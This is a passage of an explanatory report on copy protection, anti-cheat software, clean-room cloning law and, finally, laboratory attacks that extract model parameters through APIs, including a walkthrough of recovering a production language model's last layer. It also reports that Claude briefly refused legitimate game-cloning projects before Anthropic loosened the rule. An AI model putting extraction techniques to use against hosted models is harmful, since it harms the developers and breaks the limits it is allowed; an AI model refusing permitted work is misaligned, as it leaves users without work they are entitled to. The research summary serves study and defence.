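Most of the games in the September batch were old. *Mortal Kombat 1*, for example, had been on sale since 2023, so its crack probably cost the publisher very little. The crack of *Pragmata* was a more serious loss, because the game was only a month old and Volckmann found that piracy does damage that soon after release.

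### The suit against voices38

Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California in September 2026. The complaint listed 26 games, from *FIFA 20* to *Resident Evil Requiem*, but the list was already out of date because voices38 had released more cracks. According to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, this was apparently Denuvo's first case against a cracker in a US court.

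Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of the games, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement. It relied instead on section 1201, which bans circumvention and allows anyone harmed by a violation to sue. It asked for damages and an order forbidding voices38 to circumvent its protection in any game, including future games. Even if the defendant never appears in court, such an order could make it easier to get accounts and download links taken down.

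The suit immediately affected people it didn't name. On 28 September, Sobiraj reported in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that DenuvOwO was closing down because of Denuvo's legal action. Tagliaferri noted in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* that the full cracks were continuing anyway. So few people do this work that a lawsuit can noticeably reduce the supply of cracks by frightening off one group, even if the defendant ignores it.

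Denuvo still had to find out who the defendant was. In October the court allowed it to demand records from three companies, and Van der Sar describes the results in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*:

- Discord, a chat service, had only the name of a deleted account, with no email address, phone number or IP address.
- Reddit handed over nothing and raised eleven objections, some of them based on the constitutional right to free speech.
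- Valve, which runs Steam, supplied records for seven accounts. They had seven different email addresses and various billing names, and the billing and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States.

One of the Steam accounts was marked as deleted on the day the court approved the demands. Denuvo took this as a sign that voices38 knew about the case.

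In late November, Denuvo asked for another 90 days to identify the defendant. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) gives the requested deadline as 15 March. Denuvo plans to pursue email and internet providers, a private file-sharing site and cryptocurrency addresses. Several of these steps would need further court orders or legal action abroad.

It isn't clear whether Irdeto's newer versions can protect a launch again. They haven't stopped voices38, who cracked *Atomfall* in October and *Phantom Blade Zero* in November. But the closure of DenuvOwO may have made same-day bypasses less common, which would be worth more to a publisher than stopping voices38. By Volckmann's estimates, a crack six weeks after release costs the $100 million game a quarter as much as one in the release week.

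## The record of anti-cheat software

Anti-cheat software faces the same man-at-the-end attackers as Denuvo's copy protection, but the game publisher's position is closer to that of a company that hosts an AI model. The publisher keeps updating the online game, so a cheat may stop working within a week, whereas a cracked copy of a single-player game keeps working for as long as its owner wants it. The publisher can also ban the cheater's account and keep some information on its own servers.

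Most cheats for shooting games are wallhacks, which show where opponents are hiding, or aimbots, which aim the gun for the player. Both usually read the game's memory on the cheater's computer. Opponents' positions are often in that memory because the computer needs them to draw the scene.

### Anti-cheat in the kernel

Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode, where one program can't freely read another's memory. The core of Windows and its device drivers run in kernel mode, where they can read almost everything. Windows is supposed to load only signed drivers into the kernel. Most leading anti-cheat systems have a signed driver, which cheats lack. Collins and colleagues point out that cheat sellers can't easily avoid this requirement by modifying Windows, because their customers want a download that works on a normal PC.

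This should give the defender a large advantage, but signed drivers from other companies often contain security flaws. Cheat developers commonly use those flaws to get into the kernel themselves, according to the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market*.

### Eleven games, all with cheats for sale

Collins and colleagues estimated from web traffic that the 80 cheat shops they studied together earned $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. One site, Sky Cheats, had 197,463 visits a month and an average price of $92.43. If between 0.7% and 4% of visitors bought something, it earned about $128,000 to $730,000 a month.

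This estimate may be too low. Payment records from a lawsuit showed that one shop sold 5,848 cheats for the game *Destiny 2* in 19 months, while the highest estimate from this method was 3,699.

The researchers then tested the defences of 11 popular shooters. Their 14 tests included altering game files, inserting code into the running game and loading forbidden drivers. They tried the attacks in each game's menu and during matches, and recorded whether the game blocked them, crashed or banned the player. They also followed the status pages of nine cheat shops for 37 days to see how often each cheat was working. The table lists the games from the strongest defence to the weakest.

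| Game | Where the anti-cheat runs | Cheats followed | Mean uptime | Median uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 17 | 50% | 53% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 29 | 70% | 85% |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 9 | 88% | 100% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 16 | 83% | 89% |
| The Finals | Kernel | 17 | 83% | 94% |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 10 | 74% | 100% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 25 | 77% | 97% |
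| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 15 | 72% | 100% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 11 | 86% | 97% |
| Team Fortress 2 | User mode | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Battlefield 1 | Mostly on the server | 3 | 98% | 100% |

Every game had cheats for sale. Running anti-cheat software in the kernel seems to help, but it isn't enough, since Warzone's runs there and still missed every kernel-level test. Overwatch 2 did well without a kernel driver, partly because it bans players for minor offences and requires a new phone number for each account.

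The averages also hide differences between cheats. For every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat worked throughout the period, so a cheater who chose the right product had no interruption, even in Valorant. Updates still caused trouble for sellers. Half of the cheats for The Finals went down within a day of one small patch. A later patch took five offline for two to seven days, after which they all came back.

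### What a correlation over 11 games can show

Collins and colleagues found that games with stronger defences had more expensive, less reliable cheats. The strength of a game's defence had a correlation of 0.948 with the average price of its cheats and −0.765 with their uptime. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together along an exact straight line, −1 means that one falls along such a line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

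The sample is only 11 games, and the standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.81 to 0.99 for the correlation with price and −0.94 to −0.31 for the correlation with uptime. The link with price is almost certainly real, but the link with uptime could be anywhere from weak to very strong. These intervals are too narrow, because the calculation assumes 11 independent cases and several of the games share an anti-cheat system. For example, Apex Legends, The Finals and Fortnite all use Easy Anti-Cheat.

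The researchers also had to turn a ranking, which depended partly on their own judgement, into numbers between 0.1 and 0.9. They used each game's average price because prices varied so much between shops that the individual figures obscured the pattern. Averaging tends to raise a correlation.

The study concludes that strong defences make cheats more expensive, which is plausible because cheats that get past them take more work to develop. But publishers may also spend more on defence where cheaters are willing to pay more. The study found almost no correlation between a game's popularity and the price of its cheats (−0.101), but with only 11 games the true figure could be from about −0.66 to 0.53, so popularity may still affect prices.

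The tests covered only software on the player's computer, so they left out cheats that need special hardware and couldn't measure detection on the server. They may therefore underrate Battlefield 1, which relies mainly on server statistics. Uptime can miss server detection too, because a cheat can be online and working while the server collects evidence against its users.

### What servers can and can't do

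A server can make a wallhack useless by sending an opponent's position only when the player's computer needs it. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025), which covers 88 papers, describes this as part of a basic design in which the server checks everything important itself. This design is slower because the server has more work to do. Players of fast shooters notice even small delays, so commercial games usually let the player's computer predict some of the action.

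Servers can also look for inhuman play. In one of the studies reviewed, a neural network detected aimbots in an older Counter-Strike game with 98.9% accuracy from mouse and keyboard data. The same accuracy would be less impressive in a real game, where few players cheat. Suppose 10,000 of a million players cheat, and a detector catches 99% of cheaters but also flags 1% of honest players. It would flag 9,900 cheaters and 9,900 honest players.

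Kernel drivers can detect much more than a server can, including cheats that change only what appears on the screen. They can also read private data, and their faults can affect the whole computer. TechSpot's *Latest Windows 11 update is crashing Battlefield 6* (2026) reports that a Windows update crashed several games that use Javelin, publisher EA's anti-cheat system.

Alangari and Alharbi suggest that cloud gaming, where the whole game runs on the publisher's server and the player receives only video, could end the contest. This seems too optimistic, because cloud gaming would hide the game's memory, and some cheats work without reading it. In *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record*, a post from Riot Games' anti-cheat team, Koskinas describes "pixelbots" that find enemies by analysing the picture on the screen and then move the mouse.

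### Bans

A pirate whose crack fails can try another, but a cheater who gets caught may lose an account with years of progress. Many publishers also record the serial numbers of computer parts to keep banned players from returning on the same machine with a new account. Collins and colleagues note that this also makes cheats more expensive to develop, because each failed experiment may leave the developer needing another computer.

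Publishers often wait before banning a cheater. Koskinas explains that if Riot blocked every cheat immediately, cheat developers could keep adjusting each one until it got through. A delay makes it harder for them to work out how the cheat was detected. Even so, the median Valorant cheater in 2024 completed only six games before being banned, according to Riot.

Koskinas admits that no ban is permanent, since the game is free and a determined cheater can buy new accounts and hardware. Bans last longer in South Korea, where players need a national identity number, so a banned cheater has to buy a new identity. A ban's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to return under another identity, which also matters to AI developers that ban accounts for distillation.

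The risk of banning innocent players limits how aggressively publishers can act against cheaters. EA (2026) acknowledges that it could ban more people faster, but only by increasing that risk. According to Riot Games' *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Riot may require suspected cheaters to turn on Windows security features instead of banning them.

Some cheaters have moved to separate hardware that reads the computer's memory directly. A full setup costs more than $1,000, according to Koskinas. Riot blocked one such device in 2026 and called it a "$6k paperweight", according to Windows Report's *Riot Sparks Legal Debate After Vanguard Bricks Expensive DMA Cheat Cards*. Collins and colleagues' prices cover only software, so they understate what the most determined cheaters pay.

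### The publishers' own figures

Publishers often announce how many players they have banned, but these numbers are hard to interpret. The publisher of PUBG, another online shooter, banned 58,885 accounts in the last full week of August 2026 and 36,509 in the week four weeks later (Kicevski 2026, in *PUBG*). There may have been fewer cheaters, or the publisher may have caught a smaller share of them.

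How quickly a ban follows detection also matters. Kicevski (2026), in *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement*, reports figures from Respawn, the game's developer. At first, Javelin banned about 4,000 cheaters a day, but some could keep playing for up to four hours after being detected. Respawn also reversed about 1,000 false bans.

EA reports a more useful figure for *Battlefield 6*, the percentage of matches affected by at least one cheater. This includes suspected cheaters as well as confirmed ones (EA, *Battlefield 6*, 2026), which partly answers how a company can count cheaters it hasn't caught, a question raised in PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works*. The figure is still EA's own estimate, and EA revises it as new evidence comes in.

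| Date | Matches affected | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Week after launch, October 2025 | About 2% | New game |
| 1 April 2026 | 2.39% | EA was saving new defences for the next season |
| 11 May | 5.61% | The day before EA switched them on |
| 19 May | 3.14% | A week later |
| End of May | 5.09% | Cheat makers had adapted |
| End of June | 6.59% | EA was warning players before closing a loophole |
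| 25 August | 2.89% | The month's low |
| End of September | 3.41% | EA had added new detection methods |

The launch figure comes from MP1st's *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anticheat Prevented More Than 2.39 Million Cheat Attempts*, and the August figure comes from Kicevski (2026), *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*. The other figures come from EA's monthly posts or reports of them. EA changed its method in July, so the later figures may not be fully comparable with the earlier ones.

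The new measures in May cut the rate by 2.47 percentage points in about a week, but within another 12 days cheaters had regained 1.95 points, or 79% of the reduction. EA attributes the rebound to a loophole it had deliberately left open. The game requires a security chip, which many cheaters were faking, but EA had tolerated apparent fakes because some honest players had faulty motherboards.

EA also counts how many cheat products and sellers are reporting failures, detections or downtime. In June it counted 107 out of 112, but the share of affected matches was the highest in the table. A product is included even if only one of its features fails, so the count is a poor measure of whether people can still cheat.

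Riot's record suggests that cheating increases when a defender stops responding. Riot released no updates over its holiday break, and the share of ranked Valorant games with a cheater rose, briefly reaching 10% in Brazil. After updates resumed, the global share fell below 1%, according to a January 2025 post by Koskinas. Some of the rise may have come from people having more time to play over the holidays, but its timing closely matches the pause in updates.

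Cheaters appear in under 1% of *Valorant* matches and 3.41% of *Battlefield 6* matches, but this doesn't show that *Valorant* has a smaller share of cheaters, because its matches have fewer players. A *Valorant* match has ten players, so if 1% of matches have a cheater, about one player in 1,000 is cheating. In *Battlefield 6*, with 64 players in a match, 3.41% means about one in 1,800.

### Price and uptime

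When a publisher renews its anti-cheat software every week, the price of a working cheat and the share of time it works are much more informative than whether the software has been broken. All 11 games that Collins and colleagues studied were broken, so by that measure Valorant's defence is no better than Battlefield 1's.

A cheat's price and the share of time it works can be combined into the cost of a month of actual use. If a cheat for one game costs $100 a month and works half the time, a month of use costs $200. If a cheat for another game costs $20 a month and works 98% of the time, a month of use costs about $20.40. The first game's anti-cheat software makes cheating roughly ten times as expensive as the second's, even though both games have cheats for sale. A fuller estimate would add the cost of replacing banned accounts and hardware.

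Defenders can make cheats harder to develop by making each break less reusable. *Watching the Watchers*, by Collins, Muench and Chothia, describes a system that gives players different builds of the same game and changes them at fairly regular intervals. A cheat developer has to make a separate cheat for each build or write a much more complicated one that works on all of them. This is close to the renewable protection that Abrath and colleagues proposed, applied to a commercial product.

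Price and uptime are good measures for attacks that have to keep working. They could apply to an AI developer's rules of behaviour, since users may need a new way around those rules whenever the developer changes its safeguards. They are much less useful for judging the secrecy of weights, because a thief has to copy the weights only once.

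## Products cloned from their behaviour, and what courts allowed

A competitor can copy what a product does without breaking its protection, by writing a new program that behaves the same way. The original code may stay secret, but its owner is no longer the only one selling that capability. Courts have often allowed this, though contracts can restrict it.

### The IBM PC

IBM launched its Personal Computer in August 1981. It bought most of the parts from other companies, and Microsoft was free to license the operating system to IBM's rivals. The main piece IBM owned was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program stored in a chip. The BIOS starts the computer and provides routines that other programs call to read the keyboard, write to the screen or use the disks. A rival's machine could run all the PC's software only if its own BIOS handled those calls the same way.

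IBM printed the BIOS code in its reference manuals and, according to History of Information, wrongly assumed that publishing the specifications would prevent unlicensed copying. Publication did create a legal problem for rivals, because engineers who had read the code would struggle to prove they hadn't copied it. motd.co's *Phoenix Technologies* (2013) points out that two good low-level routines for the same job will look somewhat alike, so a cloner couldn't defend itself by showing that no lines matched.

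The solution was a clean room, which uses two teams. The first studies the original and writes a specification of what it does. Here is an invented entry for a real BIOS service:

```
When a program calls interrupt 16 with the value 14 in register AH:
show the character whose code is in register AL at the cursor,
then move the cursor one place to the right.
```

A lawyer checks that the specification contains none of the original code. The second team, which has never seen that code, then writes a program from the specification alone. If some of the program's lines match IBM's, the company making the clone can use its records to show that the team wrote them independently, which copyright law allows. A clean room is no defence against a patent, because independently developing a patented invention still infringes the patent.

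| Date | Event | Months after IBM's launch |
|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | Columbia Data Products introduces the first compatible machine | 10 |
| November 1982 | Compaq announces its portable PC | 15 |
| March 1983 | Compaq's machine goes on sale | 19 |
| May 1984 | Phoenix has a compatible BIOS that any manufacturer can license | 33 |

The first date is the least certain. The Computer History Museum says that Columbia's engineers worked in a clean room, but the podcast Advent of Computing (2019) found little to confirm how they designed the machine. It also notes that some early "compatible" computers weren't fully compatible, and that IBM sued Eagle and Cordata for copying its BIOS. Compaq took the slower route of writing its own BIOS and spent $1 million on it, according to This Day in Tech History's *Attack of the Clones*.

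IBM therefore had no fully compatible competitor for between 10 and 19 months, depending on whether Columbia's machine counts. Phoenix's BIOS mattered more for the market as a whole, because manufacturers could then buy a licence instead of paying for their own clean room or risking a lawsuit. The delay between the first clone and Phoenix's BIOS resembles the one between a researcher's first break of a console and the download that lets ordinary owners use it. Since IBM had published its code, these delays measure how long its rivals needed to do the engineering in a way they could defend in court, not how long IBM kept a secret.

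### Samba

Samba, a free program that lets Linux and other systems share files with Windows computers, took much longer to catch up with its target. Andrew Tridgell wrote the first version in December 1991 and January 1992, as a PhD student in Australia, by recording the messages sent between computers on a network. He later compared the method to learning French by sitting in a café and noting what customers say and what the waiter then brings. The Samba developers also wrote tools that sent the same random requests to a Windows server and to Samba and reported any difference in the replies.

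One student cloned Microsoft's basic file sharing in about two months, but Microsoft kept adding to its system. Windows 2000 introduced Active Directory, which manages the users and computers on a company's network. The clone, Samba, could not fully stand in for an Active Directory server until December 2012, almost 13 years later, even though its developers had Microsoft's own documentation for the last five of those years. Microsoft had to supply it after losing a European competition case. The BIOS was small and had to stay much the same so that existing programs would keep working. A large service that keeps changing is far harder to clone completely, even if a useful part of it can be cloned in weeks.

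### Three rulings on copyright

Accolade, a games publisher, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. It turned down a licence because Sega would have become the exclusive manufacturer of all its games. According to the court's opinion on Digital Law Online, Accolade instead bought a console and three game cartridges and disassembled the games' machine code into readable source code. It wrote a manual of the console's requirements and used it to develop its own games. Sega sued because disassembling a program involves copying it.

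Accolade won on appeal. *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (Reinhardt, 1992) held that disassembly is fair use if the person has a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the parts of the program that copyright doesn't protect, such as the functional requirements for compatibility. According to EDUCAUSE's *Decompilation as a "Fair Use" of Copyrighted Programs*, the court's main worry was that Sega would otherwise get a monopoly over how its console worked without meeting the stricter requirements for a patent.

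How the cloner got the code also matters. Six weeks earlier, another appeals court had ruled against Atari Games, which had reverse engineered the program that locked unlicensed games out of Nintendo's console. Atari had also obtained Nintendo's source code from the US Copyright Office by falsely saying that it needed the code for a lawsuit. Tener (1993) notes in *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering* that getting the code this way "taints" work that would otherwise have been fair use. A company that used stolen weights to train a rival model would presumably have the same problem.

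Sony v. Connectix went further than Sega. Connectix sold a program that ran PlayStation games on a Macintosh, and had taken about six months to develop it. Its engineers copied Sony's BIOS many times during development, but the finished product contained none of Sony's code. Sony argued that the engineers had made more copies than they needed. In February 2000 the court ruled that engineers don't have to choose a less efficient method just to make fewer copies. It accepted that Sony might lose console sales, but said that copyright gave Sony no control over the market for machines that play its games. Sony bought the program the following year and stopped selling it.

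Google v. Oracle concerned code that Google copied into its finished product. In the Java programming language, a declaration such as `max(a, b)` names a task and its inputs, while separate implementing code finds the larger number. Google wrote its own implementing code for Android phones but copied about 11,500 lines of declarations so that Java programmers could keep using the names they knew. That was about 0.4% of the Java code at issue, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Ends Decade-Long Software Copyright Battle* (2021). ABA Journal's *Google's use of Java code was fair use* reports that about a hundred engineers then worked for more than three years on the rest of Android.

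Oracle sued Google in 2010 and sought up to $9 billion. Google won twice in the trial court and lost both times on appeal. In 2021, 11 years after the suit began, the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the copying was fair use. The justices avoided deciding whether copyright covers such declarations at all. They relied heavily on how closely the declarations were tied to ideas that nobody can own, according to the law firm CLL. A cloner who copies an interface therefore has a good fair use argument but no guarantee of winning.

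### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It applies to people who steal the information or break a promise of confidence, but generally not to someone who buys the product and works out how it functions. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 expressly excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. A European Union directive from the same year allows people to study, take apart and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to.

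The reasoning is similar to that in Sega. A patent holder has to publish the invention and gets about 20 years of exclusive rights in return. If a trade secret also bound people who had discovered it for themselves, its owner would have a monopoly with no time limit and would never have to publish anything.

Sellers can try to get around this by making customers promise not to reverse engineer the product. Whether that works depends heavily on the country, as in the dispute between SAS Institute, which sells statistical software, and World Programming. World Programming bought copies of a cheap edition of SAS, studied how it behaved and wrote a program that ran the same scripts. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright doesn't protect what a program does, and that a licensed user may observe and test it to learn the ideas behind it. European law overrides licence terms that say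 otherwise. But in 2015 a US jury found that World Programming had broken the licence and obtained it by deceit. The court tripled the damages to $79 million, and an appeals court upheld the award.

Volunteers who wrote a free substitute for Battle.net, the servers on which people played Blizzard's games, also lost in court. In 2005 an appeals court held them to terms of use that banned reverse engineering, and found that they had violated section 1201 as well. Hosted AI models are in a similar position, because customers need an account and must accept the developer's terms, which often forbid distillation. But these terms bind only those who agree to them, so they may not cover someone who finds a collection of the model's answers elsewhere.

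Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets. Such suits would be much harder to win against a rival who had only observed a product than against someone who took files or broke a promise.

### Rewriting software with AI

A clean room used to be too expensive for most projects. According to Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI*, it required two separate teams, legal oversight and months or years of work, so accepting the owner's licence terms was usually cheaper. AI coding agents have drastically cut the cost of a clean room.

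In March 2026 Dan Blanchard released a new version of chardet, a widely used library that detects how a text file encodes its characters. Mark Pilgrim had created it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Blanchard, who now maintains the library, wanted a more permissive licence, so he had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the code. The work took "roughly five days" and made the library 48 times faster, according to *AI can rewrite open source code* (2026).

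According to Blanchard, whom Simon Willison quotes, Claude started in an empty repository without the old source code and had instructions not to base anything on code under such licences. LWN reports Pilgrim's objection that this was no clean room because the maintainers knew the original well. Pilgrim seems right about that, and Claude had probably seen chardet's public code in training too. But Connectix's engineers had also studied the code they were replacing. A clean room is evidence of independent work, but a court would still have to decide whether the new code copies protected parts of the old. *License Laundering with a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that nobody had sued by 13 March.

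The next prominent case involved commercial software whose source code isn't public. In October 2026, Brandon Thomas released free imitations of seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop, made with Claude Opus 5.5. The model had come out only about two weeks earlier (Guadamuz, 2026, *Recreating Adobe*). Thomas says the programs are based on public specifications, such as Adobe's description of the Photoshop file format, and on observing how Adobe's products behave. Guadamuz cautions that it isn't clear how much Claude did or whether Thomas's clean-room claim would stand up.

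The clones were far from complete. In *Software is over*, Downes (2026) tried the substitute for Lightroom, Adobe's photo editor, and couldn't import raw files from a camera. Thomas had projected roughly full parity within a month, but then told users that the project was not "anywhere close to ready". According to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026), the project's roadmap listed it as 45% ready for real work and 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours from parity. Twenty agents working around the clock would finish in five to nine days if the work divided evenly and the estimate were right. Neither is likely, because the missing features are often obscure ones that somebody first has to notice. In early November, Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* predicted lawsuits and still described the programs as under development, though Thomas's company had added imitations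 of office and design software.

AI developers can also make their models refuse to clone products. In late October, Anthropic blocked Claude from cloning games, and game developers complained that it was rejecting their legitimate projects. Anthropic loosened the rule within about a week, and Claude now offers to build an original game in the same genre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*. Walled Culture expects such limits to push people towards open-weight models, which seems likely for anyone determined to make a clone.

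### How far this applies to AI models

Someone copying a model through its API is in much the same position as Tridgell was with Samba, because they can observe only how the system behaves. Their copy can also be useful long before it is complete.

A BIOS has a limited set of services, and an engineer can write down the correct response for each. The comparison with a large language model fails because nobody, including the model's developer, can write such a specification for it. A copier therefore trains the new model directly on the original's answers, with no written description in between to filter out protected material.

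This may weaken the copier's legal position. Ross Intelligence used material derived from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool, and likened this to the copying in Sega and Google. In February 2025 a judge rejected the comparison, partly because those cases concerned computer code that competitors had to copy to reach its functional elements. An appeals court has since also ruled against Ross, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. Westlaw's text also had human authors, whereas it is doubtful whether anyone owns copyright in a model's answers.

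Training also changes how much work copying takes. Thomas's agents have to build every missing Adobe feature, so their work grows with the number of features, whereas a model trained on another's answers can pick up abilities that nobody has listed. But a trained copy is harder to check and repair. A BIOS maker could test its clone by running existing PC programs and then fix the faulty routine. A trained copy may match the original on every question its makers thought to ask and still fail on others, and it has no single routine to fix. IBM's 10 to 19 months and Samba's 13 years are therefore poor guides to how quickly a rival could copy a model.

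## Laboratory extraction of model parameters through an API

Since 2016, researchers have measured how much of a hosted model they can recover from its answers. They have recovered simple statistical models completely and small neural networks almost completely. The most they have recovered from commercial language models is the last layer, and providers responded by making their APIs return less information.

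### What counts as a copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish four aims, listed here from the hardest to the easiest:

| Aim | What the copy must do |
|---|---|
| Exact extraction | Have the same weights as the original |
| Functional equivalence | Give the same answer to every possible input |
| Fidelity | Agree with the original on most inputs of some kind, including its mistakes |
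| Accuracy | Be right about as often as the original |

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly. A copy that repeats all 100 labels has 100% fidelity to the original and 90% accuracy. Another copy corrects all ten mistakes but gets five other photographs wrong, so it has 95% accuracy and only 85% fidelity. A rival who wants to sell a product would prefer the second copy, while someone looking for inputs that fool the original would prefer the first because it has the same weaknesses.

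Exact extraction is impossible from answers alone. Besides rearranging a network's units, a developer could rescale its weights without changing any answer. In many networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. This rule is called ReLU. Here are two tiny networks with one input and one neuron:

```
3 × max(0, 2x − 4)
6 × max(0, x − 2)
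```

Both return 0 until x reaches 2, and 6x − 12 after that, so anyone working only through an API can at best recover a functionally equivalent model.

### Linear models

A linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, called the bias, so d + 1 suitable answers are enough to recover one with d inputs. For example, a lender might score loan applications with this formula and keep the three numbers w₁, w₂ and b secret:

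```
score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + b
```

An outsider submits three applications:

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 |

Adding 1 to the income raises the score by 2, so w₁ is 2. Adding 2 to the debt lowers it by 6, so w₂ is −3. The first row then gives 2 − 3 + b = 4, so b is 5. The outsider now has the whole model, however much data the lender used to build it. The choice of applications matters, though. An income of 3 and a debt of 1 would have been useless as the third query, because the first two rows already imply a score of 8.

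*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that this worked on real services. The services returned probabilities, which a standard formula converts into raw scores. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying a model for recognising handwritten digits on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Models that chose between two categories took 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices.

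The obvious defence is to return only the decision, so that a lender would answer "approve" or "refuse" and scores of 4 and 6 would look the same. Tramèr and colleagues could still build copies that agreed with several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Small neural networks

An attacker can copy a neural network by training another one on its answers, but the copy won't be exact. Jagielski and colleagues copied a model that classified pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of test pictures, but on only about 60% of inputs made of random numbers. Even when a copy started from the same random weights as the original and saw the training examples in the same order, agreement rose only to 93.7%. Tiny differences in how the hardware did the arithmetic were enough to make the two models diverge.

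Jagielski and colleagues therefore also calculated the weights directly. As an input to a ReLU network changes steadily, the output follows a straight line that bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. In the tiny network above, the bend is at x = 2, where the slope changes from 0 to 6. The position and sharpness of each bend give equations for that neuron's weights. They used about 1.2 million queries to recover networks with one hidden layer and 100,000 parameters. On average, the copies classified 2 of 10,000 test images differently from the originals.

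*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treated extracting a model as an attack on a cipher, with the weights as the key. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to design ciphers that withstand attackers who can choose the inputs, whereas developers design neural networks to be accurate. The attack copied a network with 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, using about 3 million queries, and the copy's outputs never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The attack also worked on deeper networks, but the largest of these had only 4,020 parameters.

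Deep networks were hard to extract because the method found each neuron's weights but not whether all their signs should be reversed. An attacker had to try every combination, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ of them. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues found a way to work out the signs without trying every combination. In a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, they found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The test covered only the signs, so it doesn't show that anyone has extracted a whole network of that size.

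These attacks used the network's full numerical output, but later ones needed only the predicted label. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that extracts a network of 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single processor core. Another team soon published a label-only method for deep networks and argued that its running time grows only polynomially with network size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They found that a single neuron that is almost always switched on can stop the attack, and that finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

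The early attackers also had to know the network's architecture. Several recent papers, including *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), try to do without this knowledge. Some other results depend on help that a real customer wouldn't get. For example, *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) calls its experiments "assisted extraction" because several steps used information from inside the target model.

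None of these methods works on a large language model. Most of them rely on making tiny changes to numerical inputs, but a language model's input is text, which can't be changed by such small amounts. Language models are also thousands of times larger, return less precise outputs and contain components that the methods can't handle.

### The last layer of a language model

In early 2024, two teams independently found that commercial APIs revealed part of the language models behind them. A language model passes a list of numbers from each layer to the next, and the length of this list is the model's hidden width. The last layer turns the final list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The width is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so the scores can't all vary independently.

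Here is an invented model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. Its final list is (a, b), and its last layer computes these scores:

| Token | Score |
|---|---|
| cat | a |
| dog | b |
| fish | a + b |
| bird | a − b |

The score for "fish" is always the sum of the scores for "cat" and "dog", and the score for "bird" is always their difference. Someone who sees enough answers will notice that only two of the four scores can vary independently, which reveals the width. The fixed relationships also reveal the last layer, but not completely. The model would give the same answers if it instead passed on p = a + b and q = a − b, and computed the scores as (p + q) / 2 for "cat", (p − q) / 2 for "dog", p for "fish" and q for "bird".

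In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's models with the company's permission. The API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the score of any token. The researchers combined these two features to recover the scores of all tokens.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
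|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, then deleted the data. They did not extract the other layers, in order to protect the weights, and they agreed not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models.

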